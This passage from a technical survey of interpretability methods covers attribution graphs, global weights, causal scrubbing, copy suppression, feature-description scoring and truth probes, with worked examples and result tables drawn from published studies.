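| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two clusters behave as their correlations suggest. The first responds to the word "pills" and makes the model more careful, and the second responds to "ridiculous" and makes it less careful. Switching off the first cluster also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5 to 21 percent, so part of the effect may come from damage to the model.

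The third and fourth clusters have the opposite effect from what their correlations suggest. The "medication safety deflection" cluster was more active on rewordings that led to less harmful advice, but switching it off eliminated harmful advice instead of increasing it. Its label is also misleading, because it implies that the cluster reduces harmful advice.

The interventions were also run only on the original message, so the evidence across the rewordings is still correlational. The same experiment could be repeated on each rewording.

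### Counting small patterns

One way to compare graphs without matching individual features is to look for network motifs, a technique from biology. Motifs are small wiring patterns that appear more often in a network than in random networks with similar numbers of connections. One motif is the feed-forward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B. Lindsey and colleagues describe an example in Gemma-2 2B, where "Dallas" features promote "Austin" both directly and through "Texas" features.

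A researcher can count these patterns in graphs for completely different texts, since the counts don't depend on what the features mean. The weakness of this approach is that, for the same reason, two graphs can have the same counts and describe unrelated computations. Some patterns also follow from the design of a transformer. Edges only run forward through the layers, so cycles are impossible, and every layer receives the output of all earlier layers, so shortcuts form easily. For a fair comparison, random networks need the same constraints.

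Motif counts could help someone find unusual graphs in a large collection, but an unusual count doesn't show that the pattern affects the answer. Establishing what the pattern does would still require intervening on the features involved.

### Detecting faulty reasoning steps

Summary statistics become more useful when they have a outcome to predict. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used them to detect mistakes in written reasoning. They had Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, with transcoders in place of its MLPs, solve problems step by step, and built a graph for each step. They trained a classifier to predict from each graph whether the step was correct. Its inputs included the number of active features, their strength and layers, the density of the connections, and the model's confidence in its output.

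The problems were logical expressions, arithmetic expressions, and school math word problems from GSM8K. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen faulty step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
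| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

On the type of problem it was trained on, the classifier beats every graph-free method the team tried, including simple probes on the model's activations. But it transfers badly to other types. The classifier trained on arithmetic drops from 92.5 to 57.0 on GSM8K, which also requires arithmetic, and the one trained on logic does worse than guessing on GSM8K. Training on all three types works well for arithmetic and GSM8K, but only because the classifier has then seen examples of each, so there is no reason to expect good results on a fourth type.

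The scores on natural language are also too low for practical use. To catch 95 percent of the faulty steps in GSM8K, the classifier would also flag about 80 percent of the correct ones. The researchers say the method requires too much computation to be a practical checker and present it as a way to study errors.

Most of this evidence is correlational. The classifier may partly detect difficult steps, which are more often wrong, rather than the errors themselves. But Zhao and colleagues also corrected two mistakes by changing the activity of individual features. In one, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced the flag to a very active feature associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero, the model did the addition first and got the right answer. They corrected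 the other mistake by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

These two cases show that a single feature can cause a mistake, and that the classifier can help a person find it. They don't show that the graph statistics reflect causes of error in general. Testing that would require applying the same rule for choosing a feature to many flagged steps, and measuring how often the intervention fixes a wrong step and how often it spoils a correct one.

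## Reading connections from the weights instead of from prompts

An attribution graph describes one run of a model, but the model's weights are the same on every run. If researchers could read the connections between features directly from the weights, their explanation wouldn't depend on any prompt, and they wouldn't have to choose a template or collect natural text first. Several methods attempt this, but nearly all of them still need text at some stage.

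### Splitting an effect into activation and weight

Dunefsky and colleagues showed in 2024 that transcoders make part of this possible, as Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) recount in *Circuit Insights*. Each feature in a transcoder adds its activation, multiplied by a fixed decoder vector d, to the residual stream. A later feature reads the stream by taking its dot product with a fixed encoder vector e. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so one can separate out the part that comes from an earlier feature s:

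direct effect of s on t = aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

The activation aₛ changes with the input, while the term in brackets stays fixed. Researchers call this fixed term the global weight from s to t. In a cross-layer transcoder, where one feature writes to several layers, they first add up the decoder vectors for all the layers between s and t.

Suppose the residual stream has only three entries, the "Dallas" feature has the decoder vector (1, 0.5, 0), and the "Texas" feature has the encoder vector (0.2, 0.6, 0.9). The global weight is the dot product of these vectors, 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.5. This weight is the same in every text, but the effect of "Dallas" on "Texas" also depends on how active "Dallas" is. In a text where "Dallas" has an activation of 4, it adds 2.0 to the input of "Texas". In an email that mentions the city in passing, its activation might be 1 and its effect 0.5. In a recipe, both would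 be zero.

The split is clean only for effects that stay at one token and pass directly along the residual stream. If "Dallas" influences a feature at a later token, an attention head has to carry the information there, and the amount depends on how strongly the head attends to "Dallas" on that prompt. The weights in an attribution graph include these attention routes, so they are fixed only for one prompt. Global weights leave them out, which is a serious problem for studying any behaviour that combines information from different parts of a text.

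Global weights also describe the transcoder rather than the model. Error nodes correct the transcoder's errors on a single prompt, but global weights have no equivalent correction across all prompts.

### Why large weights can mean nothing

Transcoders have many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. For example, three unit vectors spread as evenly as possible in a plane are 120 degrees apart, so every pair has a dot product of −0.5, whatever the features represent. Some global weights are therefore large only because there are more vectors than dimensions, an effect researchers call interference.

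For example, a "sourdough" feature could have a global weight of 1.5 to "Texas", three times the weight from "Dallas". If other inputs keep "Texas" below its threshold whenever "sourdough" is active, the connection does no harm, and training would do little to remove it. But ranking the inputs to "Texas" by weight would still put "sourdough" above "Dallas".

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call interference a central issue for moving from explaining single examples to reasoning about a model more broadly. They say that avoiding it was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. On a single prompt most features are inactive, so most interference is multiplied by an activation of zero and disappears.

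### Weighting by co-activation

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, reduce interference by counting how often two features are active together:

weighted edge from s to t = (share of the data on which s and t are both active) × (global weight from s to t)

If "Dallas" and "Texas" are both active on 2 percent of tokens, their edge becomes 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If "sourdough" and "Texas" are both active on 0.001 percent, their edge becomes 0.00001 × 1.5 = 0.000015, so "Dallas" now ranks above "sourdough" as an input to "Texas", as it should.

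But the share has to be measured on some dataset, so the ranking depends on which texts the researcher counted, even though the weights don't depend on the prompt. In reviews of bakeries in Austin, for example, "sourdough" and "Texas" might be active together often enough to reverse the order again.

The formula also favours common connections, so a link between sarcoidosis and damaged hips would score close to zero in general web text, even if the model relies on it whenever the subject comes up. It handles suppression badly as well. When one feature reliably switches another off, the two are almost never active together, so the formula removes the connection. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features, which familiar names suppress, would be an example.

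Ameisen and colleagues had tried a related correction that averages one feature's effect on another over a dataset. According to Golimblevskaia and colleagues, these averages often differed substantially from the raw weights, which makes this method sensitive to the choice of dataset too.

### A test on photographs

Chen, Li and Peng tested their weighted edges on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They trained cross-layer transcoders for three of these models. CLIP learned from images with captions, DINO from images alone, and a standard supervised model from labelled images.

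For each of 50 randomly chosen classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they built a small circuit. They ran the model on images of the class and picked the most active features in the last layer. From there they worked backwards, repeatedly adding the earlier features with the strongest edges into the circuit. They then replaced the activations of the ten earlier features with the highest weights by their averages, and measured how often the model still classified images correctly:

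| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by raw global weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by weighted edge | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The weighted edges find more important features than either of their two components alone. The result is clear for CLIP and the supervised model. For DINO, the advantage over raw weights is only 0.05, smaller than the 0.06 change in CLIP's accuracy from replacing random features.

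This is encouraging for natural inputs, because photographs of school buses share no template and one circuit had to cover the whole class. However, the experiment replaces whole features, which removes all their effects on later layers, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that any particular edge is real. A stricter test would block one edge at a time and compare the change in the later feature with the edge's weight. The paper also reports beating earlier methods by 11.0 percent on a dataset where the background misleads models about the type of bird. That result used circuits built separately for each image, so it doesn't show whether the global circuits are accurate.

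### What WeightLens recovers and misses

WeightLens, one of two methods in *Circuit Insights*, deals with interference without counting co-activations. Golimblevskaia and colleagues assume that a connection is meaningful only if its weight stands far above the others. For each transcoder feature in a language model, working from the first layer to the last, WeightLens does the following:

1. It multiplies the feature's encoder vector by the vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary, and keeps the tokens whose scores are extreme. In GPT-2, the cut-off is 4 standard deviations from the average.
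2. It computes the global weights from features in earlier layers, keeps those beyond 3 standard deviations, and adds the tokens that already describe these features.
3. It runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps the ones that activate the feature.

A script merges forms of the same word among the remaining tokens, which then become the feature's description. The researchers can add tokens whose output scores the feature raises, but they cannot check these. The method needs neither a dataset nor another language model to write the description.

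For features that respond to particular words whatever the context, the researchers report descriptions as good as or better than those from existing methods, which read many examples of text. They also found that many of a feature's strongest weights match connections in attribution graphs for prompts that activate it. This observation is qualitative, so we can't infer from it what share of a graph's edges could be recovered from the weights.

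WeightLens falls short on the many connections that hold only in certain contexts. For example, a feature might respond to "bank" only when the text is about rivers. Its weights may point clearly to "bank", but the feature stays inactive on the word alone, so step 3 removes the token. A prompt-based graph could show attention heads bringing in information from "river" and "fishing" earlier in the sentence. WeightLens can't, because a single token contains none of that information. Most of what makes natural text hard to explain depends on context, so WeightLens works better as a dictionary of simple features than as a replacement for graphs.

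For the other features, the team uses text inputs again, with a second method called CircuitLens. It samples 100 inputs that activate a feature, whether weakly or strongly, and finds which earlier features and attention heads contributed to each activation. It records how far back each head attended instead of the absolute position, so sentences of different lengths can be compared. It drops contributors that appear in too few inputs and groups the inputs by the Jaccard overlap of their remaining contributors. A language model then describes each group separately. This would suit a feature that responds to several unrelated things, but the description depends on the sampled text.

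### Splitting the weights into components

Researchers can also skip the transcoder's features and divide the model's own weight matrices into simple parts. Each part has a direction v that it reads and a direction u that it writes. If the input to the matrix is x, then

output ≈ Σ g_c · (v_c · x) · u_c

where g_c is 1 if part c is in use at that token and 0 if it is not. A part that reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas", for example, would measure how much of the "Dallas" direction is in x and add that much of the "Texas" direction to the output.

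A matrix can be divided like this in infinitely many ways, and the weights alone aren't enough to tell which one matches what the model does. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) narrows the choice by linking each part to one feature in the model's activations. During training, the same small set of active features has to reconstruct the activations and select the parts that reproduce the matrix's output. The paper shows that a transcoder is a special case of this approach.

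They trained the method on 2 billion tokens and evaluated it on one matrix in each of three language models. In Gemma-2 2B, they showed a language-model judge four texts on which one part was in use and a fifth from a different part. The judge picked out the odd one 62 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent (chance level) for an earlier method. The parts were also less redundant, with the average Jaccard overlap between the tokens on which two parts were in use falling from 0.44 to 0.03.

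Cao and colleagues score the connection between parts in different layers by multiplying two quantities. The first is u · v, which measures how well what the earlier part writes matches what the later part reads. The second is the earlier part's average contribution on tokens where the later part is in use. The score has almost the same form as a co-activation weighted edge, and it needs a dataset for the same reason.

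On the IOI task, the method recovered parts that detect duplicate names, continue repeated patterns, suppress the subject and copy the answer, without using the known circuit. It also connected a duplicate-name part and a pattern-repeating part to head 6 in layer 8, one of the known S-inhibition heads. IOI is a good check because researchers already know most of the circuit. But IOI prompts follow a template, so finding the expected connections there doesn't show that they do the same job in ordinary text.

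Another reason for caution is that the parts are trained to match the matrix's output on the training text, not to add up to the matrix itself. They may therefore describe the matrix poorly on text unlike the training text, a weakness they share with transcoders.

### Models with few nonzero weights

Interference would be less of a problem if a model had fewer connections. Gao and colleagues pursued this in 2025 by training transformers with most weights forced to zero. The remaining weights formed compact circuits that people could read, and the models kept some of their ability to predict text.

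Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a person can understand a single weight in such a model across all its training text, without choosing a task first. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at what those places have in common, such as "the token is a number from 200 to 209". The researchers tested each guess by restoring the weight only where the program said it mattered:

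recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss with the weight removed − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000, and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight at the predicted places brings the loss down to 2.002, recovery is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. The researchers then restored the weight everywhere except those places. If that gives a loss of 2.009, recovery is only 0.1, so the program has found most of the places where the weight matters. A weight counted as interpretable if recovery was at least 0.75 at the predicted places and at most 0.25 everywhere else, and the program selected no more than half of all tokens.

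The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. In the strictest test, a weight needed an average score that was reliably high enough across ten new samples of text:

| Model | Text used to write the program | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, trained on short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
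| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse training clearly makes weights easier to interpret. The two short-story models have the same architecture and differ mainly in sparsity, and the sparse one has about six times as many interpretable weights by the strictest test. The last row also shows why explanations should be tested on new text. For Pythia, 12 percent of weights looked interpretable on the original text, but almost none still did on new text.

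Even in the better of the sparse models, 85 percent of the nonzero weights fail the strictest test. The new samples also come from the same kind of text as the original ones, so the test doesn't show that an explanation found on stories would hold for emails. And even if we know when a weight matters, we may not know what it does or how it works with other weights.

### Whether sparsity merges circuits for different templates

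Sparse training could also help with templates because a model with few connections may have to use the same circuit for every wording of a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* examined sparse training for this reason but found no strong evidence that it solves the problem.

Greater overlap between templates would not by itself show that their circuits had merged, because sparse models have fewer useful connections and circuits for unrelated tasks are also likely to share more of them. A fair test has to compare the increase in overlap between two subject–verb agreement templates with the increase between unrelated tasks, such as agreement and IOI. If both rise by the same amount, the smaller number of useful connections explains the increase. Running each template's circuit on the other template, as in the transfer tests described earlier, would give more direct evidence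 of merging.

### Should explanations refer to a data distribution?

These methods are relevant to an older argument about whether an explanation of a model should depend on a data distribution, the range of text on which researchers study the model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) described transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs as collections of simple rules that people can read from the weights without running the model. One kind of rule, a skip-trigram, has the form "if the current token is Y and X appeared earlier, make Z more likely".

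A critic responded in an online forum with a counterexample. Suppose a model only ever sees four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. It must predict the last letter from the first three. No single earlier letter helps, because T and F are equally likely after A, B, C or D. Skip-trigrams that simply add up therefore can't solve the task, but two attention heads can:

- The first head attends to B if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C and writes T, or attends to D and writes F.
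- The second head attends to A if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C and writes F, or attends to D and writes T.

The rule "C leads to T", read from the first head's weights, applies only when B is absent, because attention to one token takes attention away from the others. The critic's more realistic example is a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but might switch off in computer code by attending to programming keywords and writing nothing. Someone reading its rules one at a time would miss this. The critic concluded that researchers should accept that explanations depend on data instead of trying to avoid this dependence.

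Olah replied that he saw this as competition between skip-trigrams, and compared it to proteins that block each other from binding. A table of how strongly each protein binds is still correct, but its reader has to remember that the strongest wins. He admitted that he hadn't realised this competition could produce the behaviour in the example.

Olah agreed that researchers should use data, as programmers use records of a running program. But he wants to know whether models will be safe on inputs outside the distribution studied, so he worries much more about an explanation that fails on those inputs than about a general one that is incomplete. In his own work, he saw clear patterns when he studied a language model only on arithmetic, but on the full range of training text the same components turned out to be doing other things, often most of the time. He described this investigation as very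 casual, so it is weak evidence, but anyone extending a template explanation should check for the same failure.

A commenter from Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, largely shared this concern. After skimming thousands of passages of web text, they found that sentences like those in the IOI task were not typical, and they doubted that studying such sentences in a real model was much better than training a small model on them. Olah said he might even prefer the small model, because a real one contains many overlapping circuits that a narrow set of prompts doesn't activate. But the commenter pointed out that explaining strange behaviour on narrow inputs will probably require knowing how the model behaves on broader ones.

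Another participant asked whether the term "induction head", one of the best-known findings from work on the weights, also describes what heads do on one kind of text. Olah thought that most of these heads mainly do induction, but his evidence was an informal look at their behaviour on many random examples, which are themselves drawn from a data distribution.

The critic seems to be right that weights alone are not enough. Competition for attention is one reason, and interference is another that doesn't depend on the toy example. But this doesn't justify relying on one template. Olah suggested that a general account could be combined with a particular distribution to show which parts matter there, and co-activation weighting is a simple version of this idea. It is therefore worth storing the global weights and the co-activation rates separately. For a new kind of text, a researcher can then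 recount the rates without training a new transcoder, find the edges whose scores have changed a lot, and test those first by intervening on the model.

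## Explaining one component over a whole text corpus

Most of the methods so far start with a task and look for the components that perform it. Researchers can also start with one attention head, neuron or feature and ask what it does across a whole text corpus. This removes the need for a template, but the answer can still depend on which text they examine.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

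A common way to find out what a neuron does is to run the model on many sentences and read the ones that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that this can be misleading. BERT is a 2018 language model that turns sentences into vectors. The team took the final-layer vector that represents the whole sentence and treated each of its 768 entries as a neuron.

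Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who read the top sentences from only one of these sources would have described the neuron confidently but incompletely.

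To see how common this is, the team used 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing how the team had chosen them:

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

The patterns often changed with the text collection, and neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is not evidence that the model uses it for anything in particular.

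Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, each collection covers a narrow range of language. A simple classifier could tell from the vectors which collection a sentence came from, so the strongest sentences in two collections come from different regions of the model's vector space. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic. Third, people see patterns too readily. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

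The evidence for the second cause is fairly weak. The team scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the distances among a neuron's top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. Sets with a pattern averaged 0.026, compared with 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically reliable and in the expected direction, but both scores are close to zero.

Some directions did keep a meaning across collections. The team sorted sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed it in all four collections. That is far more than chance would produce in all four, but most of the trends found in one collection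 were missing from at least one other.

### Replacing everything the hypothesis calls irrelevant

Reading more collections helps, but it doesn't measure how much of a component's behaviour a description covers. A stronger test has four steps:

1. State which inputs to the component matter and what it does with them.
2. Draw text at random from a large corpus, without choosing passages that suit the hypothesis.
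3. Replace everything the hypothesis calls irrelevant with activations from other passages.
4. Measure how much of the component's effect survives.

The last step can use the recovery score from the previous section's study of single weights. Here the researcher removes the component by replacing its whole output with its output on another passage, rather than by setting a weight to zero.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turned this idea into an algorithm that also tests the parts that are important according to a hypothesis. Suppose the input is three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one component only computes whether the first number is above 3. The component's activation on (5, 6, 7) should then be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. The algorithm makes every swap that the hypothesis allows, all at once, and measures how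 much the model's performance drops.

A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies the method to a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", after a second "urs" the head attends to the earlier "ley" and copies it. In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks "ley" as the token that follows "urs". The induction head's key comes only from this mark, its query only from the current token, and its value only from "ley" itself.

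Replacing the induction heads' output with their output on other text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table shows the percentage of this increase that each hypothesis recovered, first with the restrictions on one input at a time and then with all of them together:

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Also allows the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
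| Also allows the last three tokens in queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unrestricted | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Replaces most of that freedom with a simple rule | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

The standard account is therefore badly incomplete even for a tiny model. But the scores rise partly because each of the first four hypotheses lets more information through. A hypothesis that calls everything important would score 100 percent and explain nothing. This is why the researchers preferred the last one, which scores 5 points less but says more about what the first-layer heads do. (Its rule is that three of these heads act as if they attended only to the current token.)

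The text came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The team kept only places where the current token was one after which copying tends to help, so the sample was not random. They didn't check that copying gave the right answer in those places, so the test also covers how the model handles misleading repetitions. It does not measure what the heads do elsewhere.

Natural text also limits which hypotheses the method can test. A swap needs a second passage with the same property, and the corpus may not contain one if the hypothesis is detailed. If two properties nearly always occur together in the corpus, the method can't show which one the component responds to.

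In a later comment, one of the researchers admitted being confused about what the percentages mean. The researcher also wrote that few people had built on the method, partly because it makes explanations look bad, and that the results helped convince Redwood to abandon interpretability. Another commenter cited several successful uses, all on toy or tiny models.

### A head that suppresses copying

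The most thorough study of this kind is *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023). It tries to explain head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small across OpenWebText, a dataset built to resemble the model's training data.

In studies of narrow tasks, this head had seemed to play several different roles. On IOI, it is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the correct name. On repeated sequences of random tokens, it lowers the score of the token that should come next. In *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), where a false statement in the prompt competes with a fact the model knows, the same head strongly favours the fact.

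One explanation covers all three. When earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love". The head attends back to "love" and suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war". On IOI, the predicted word is the right answer, so this generally useful behaviour looks like a mistake.

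The researchers first looked at the 5 percent of places where the head helped the model most. About 80 percent of the ones they sampled were copy suppression. This has the same weakness as reading a neuron's top sentences, so they also tested the account on text where the head matters less. They removed everything the head does except for two things:

- It can use only the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model currently rates as most likely to come next.
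- For each of these, it can only lower the score of that same token.

The measure is the KL divergence between the model's normal prediction and its prediction under this restriction, divided by the divergence when the head's direct effect on the output is removed. The result was 0.231, so the account explains 76.9 percent of the effect. Restricting only the tokens preserves 95.2 percent, and restricting only the output preserves 81.1 percent.

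The figure depends heavily on the measure:

| What the researchers compared | Share explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average change in loss, ignoring its sign | 45% |

The head makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better. In an ordinary average, errors in the two directions can cancel, which makes the explanation look better than it is. Errors can't cancel this way in the 45 percent figure, which also includes the many places where the head changes the loss only slightly. The 45 percent figure is the better one if the aim is to predict what the head does at each token, but 82 percent is reasonable if the aim is to explain why the head is useful overall.

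The same restriction also preserves more than 50 percent of the KL effect for many other late heads, which are not thought to suppress copying. Head 7 scores highest, but its 76.9 percent should be compared with the scores of these unrelated heads, not with zero.

The account is also weaker at explaining when the head acts than what it does. In a stricter test, the researchers recomputed the head's attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token. This preserved 25 percent of the effect. The figure rose to 61 percent after they included related words and fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

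### What the unexplained share may contain

Some of the remaining 23 percent probably comes from a broader version of the same behaviour. In 42 percent of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't first. In 90 percent of these cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The restricted head can suppress only the exact token, so it loses this effect.

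The head's attention also depends on directions in the residual stream other than the predicted word's own, and the researchers don't know what these represent. In the stricter test, 57 of 6,000 predictions were far from the model's, and in 39 of these the head had attended most to a capitalised word.

The unexplained share could also contain a separate behaviour that is rare but important. If a head does something completely different on 2 percent of tokens, with ten times its average effect, that behaviour accounts for 20 percent of the total effect. A description that missed it could still explain the other 80 percent. For head 7, the account explains 88.1 percent of the effect in the 1 percent of the text where the head matters most, and a strong second behaviour would probably have lowered this figure. Such a behaviour could still be missing from the corpus, or be too rare to show up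 even in that 1 percent.

### Newer work on single components

The 2023 study is still unusual in its scope. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) notes that researchers found many known head functions in contexts they had defined in advance. It lists copy suppression among these, although the account of copy suppression covers general web text.

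*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) compares two sentence beginnings and records how the model's probability for every possible next token differs between them. It then changes only the attention of the chosen heads and checks whether the same continuations become more or less likely. This avoids having to choose two answers to compare, but the inputs are still matched pairs.

The study of single weights, in which most explanations failed on new text, is closer to the four-step test. Much of the recent work on large models is on features. One language model writes descriptions of the features, and another scores them.

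### Why descriptions fail away from the strongest activations

Researchers usually collect the passages on which a feature is most active and prompt a language model to describe what they have in common. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages. The 100 with the highest activation all mention Texas, but only 360 of the other 900 do. The explanation "mentions of Texas" would get a perfect score on the top 100 passages, even though it fits only 46 percent of the 1,000.

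Features often respond to more than one thing. Golimblevskaia and colleagues applied CircuitLens to Gemma-2 2B and found an average of 4.5 groups of inputs per feature in layer 7. The number depends on the clustering settings, but a description based on the top passages could easily cover only one of these groups.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) provides direct evidence that the choice of examples affects scores. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, stores 17-token snippets cut around the points where a feature is most active. Chen compared these with natural passages, cut from web text at random points. A commercial model read each feature's description and predicted the feature's activation on every token. For 44 of 49 features, its predictions correlated better with the real activations on the stored snippets than on the natural passages. A small model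 trained on the snippets scored 63 percent lower on natural text.

The two kinds of passage also differ in length and content, so weaker activations alone don't explain these drops. The descriptions were still informative on natural text, where the commercial model's correlation was 0.331, compared with 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions.

Chen also found that some tests of descriptions can be done well with little use of the description. In a "fuzzing" test, a language model sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the description. In 91.3 percent of Neuronpedia's active examples, the strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while language models given the descriptions scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, and the rule's score falls to 0.880 if the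 marks in inactive examples are placed at random. But a rule that only counts the marks, ignoring their positions, still reaches 0.969.

A similar problem affects an older OpenAI benchmark, in which each file lists the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, followed by random ones. Predicting activity on the first five passages and none on the rest gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the neuron descriptions. A predictor can therefore score competitively by recognising the strongly activating passages, without knowing which tokens activate the neuron.

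### Scoring across the whole range

Some recent methods sample weaker activations too. *DECODE* (2026) divides a feature's active examples into four groups by strength and takes five from each. It also tests whether a description separates active examples from random inactive ones, for whole passages and for single tokens.

CircuitLens divides activations into 20 bins to choose its sample of weak and strong inputs. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so it gives each activation in a bin of n activations a weight of 1/n^0.9. A bin with a thousand times as many activations as another gets only about twice the total weight.

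The results of Golimblevskaia and colleagues don't yet show that sampling the whole range of activations gives better descriptions. The best scores came from their method applied to the strongest activations in 2.3 billion tokens, while the version that sampled the whole range used only 24 million. A fair comparison would use the same text for both. Descriptions read from the weights avoid the sampling problem, but they covered only 25 to 59 percent of features, depending on the model.

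It is still common to describe a feature using the contexts that activate it most strongly. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o writes and scores each description using only these contexts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the ten strongest sentences to write each description, and attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the scoring procedure. Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same text and sampling.

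A single score also can't show whether a description is too broad or too narrow. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that when a model writes new examples from a description that is too broad, many of them won't activate the feature. When the description is too narrow, a model using it to recognise known active examples will miss some. *FADE* (2025) combines several such tests, but they can't make up for text missing from the dataset. Its descriptions had gaps because the dataset left out concepts such as line breaks.

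Tests with equal numbers of active and inactive passages also overstate how precise a description will be on natural text. Suppose a description matches 90 percent of the passages that activate a feature and 5 percent of those that don't. In a balanced test, 95 percent of the passages it matches are active. If the feature is active on only 1 percent of a corpus, the description matches 0.9 percent of all passages correctly and 4.95 percent wrongly, so only 15 percent of its matches are active. Researchers should therefore report the rate of false matches on random text, along with separate scores for weak and strong activations and the score of the best rule that ignores the description.

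## Moving probes and steering directions from constructed pairs to real text

In the previous section, researchers started with a component and tested what it responds to. To build a probe, they instead start with a property, such as whether a statement is true, and train a small classifier to read it from the model's activations. They derive a steering direction from the same kind of data, but add it to the activations to change the model's behavior. The data usually consists of matched template sentences, so probes and steering directions can fail on natural text even if they work perfectly on the templates.

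### From pairs of sentences to a direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" to make true and false statements. They ran Llama 2 models on each statement and stored the residual-stream vector h at the final full stop, where the model can already have combined information from the whole sentence. A linear probe turns this vector into a probability:

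p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here μ is the average of the training vectors, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression adjusts the vector w until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.

The difference-of-means direction needs no such fitting. It is the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

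A researcher can use θ as a probe by putting it in place of w, or steer with it:

new h = h + αθ

The number α sets the strength. At α = 1, this moves the average false statement exactly onto the average true one.

### How the template gets into the direction

Suppose, with invented numbers, that h has only two entries. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 if the city and country belong together and −2 if they don't. On the template, the two entries always have the same sign, so θ = (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). The table shows what happens when the researcher applies this direction to sentences with "not":

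| Statement | Truth | h | Score θ · h |
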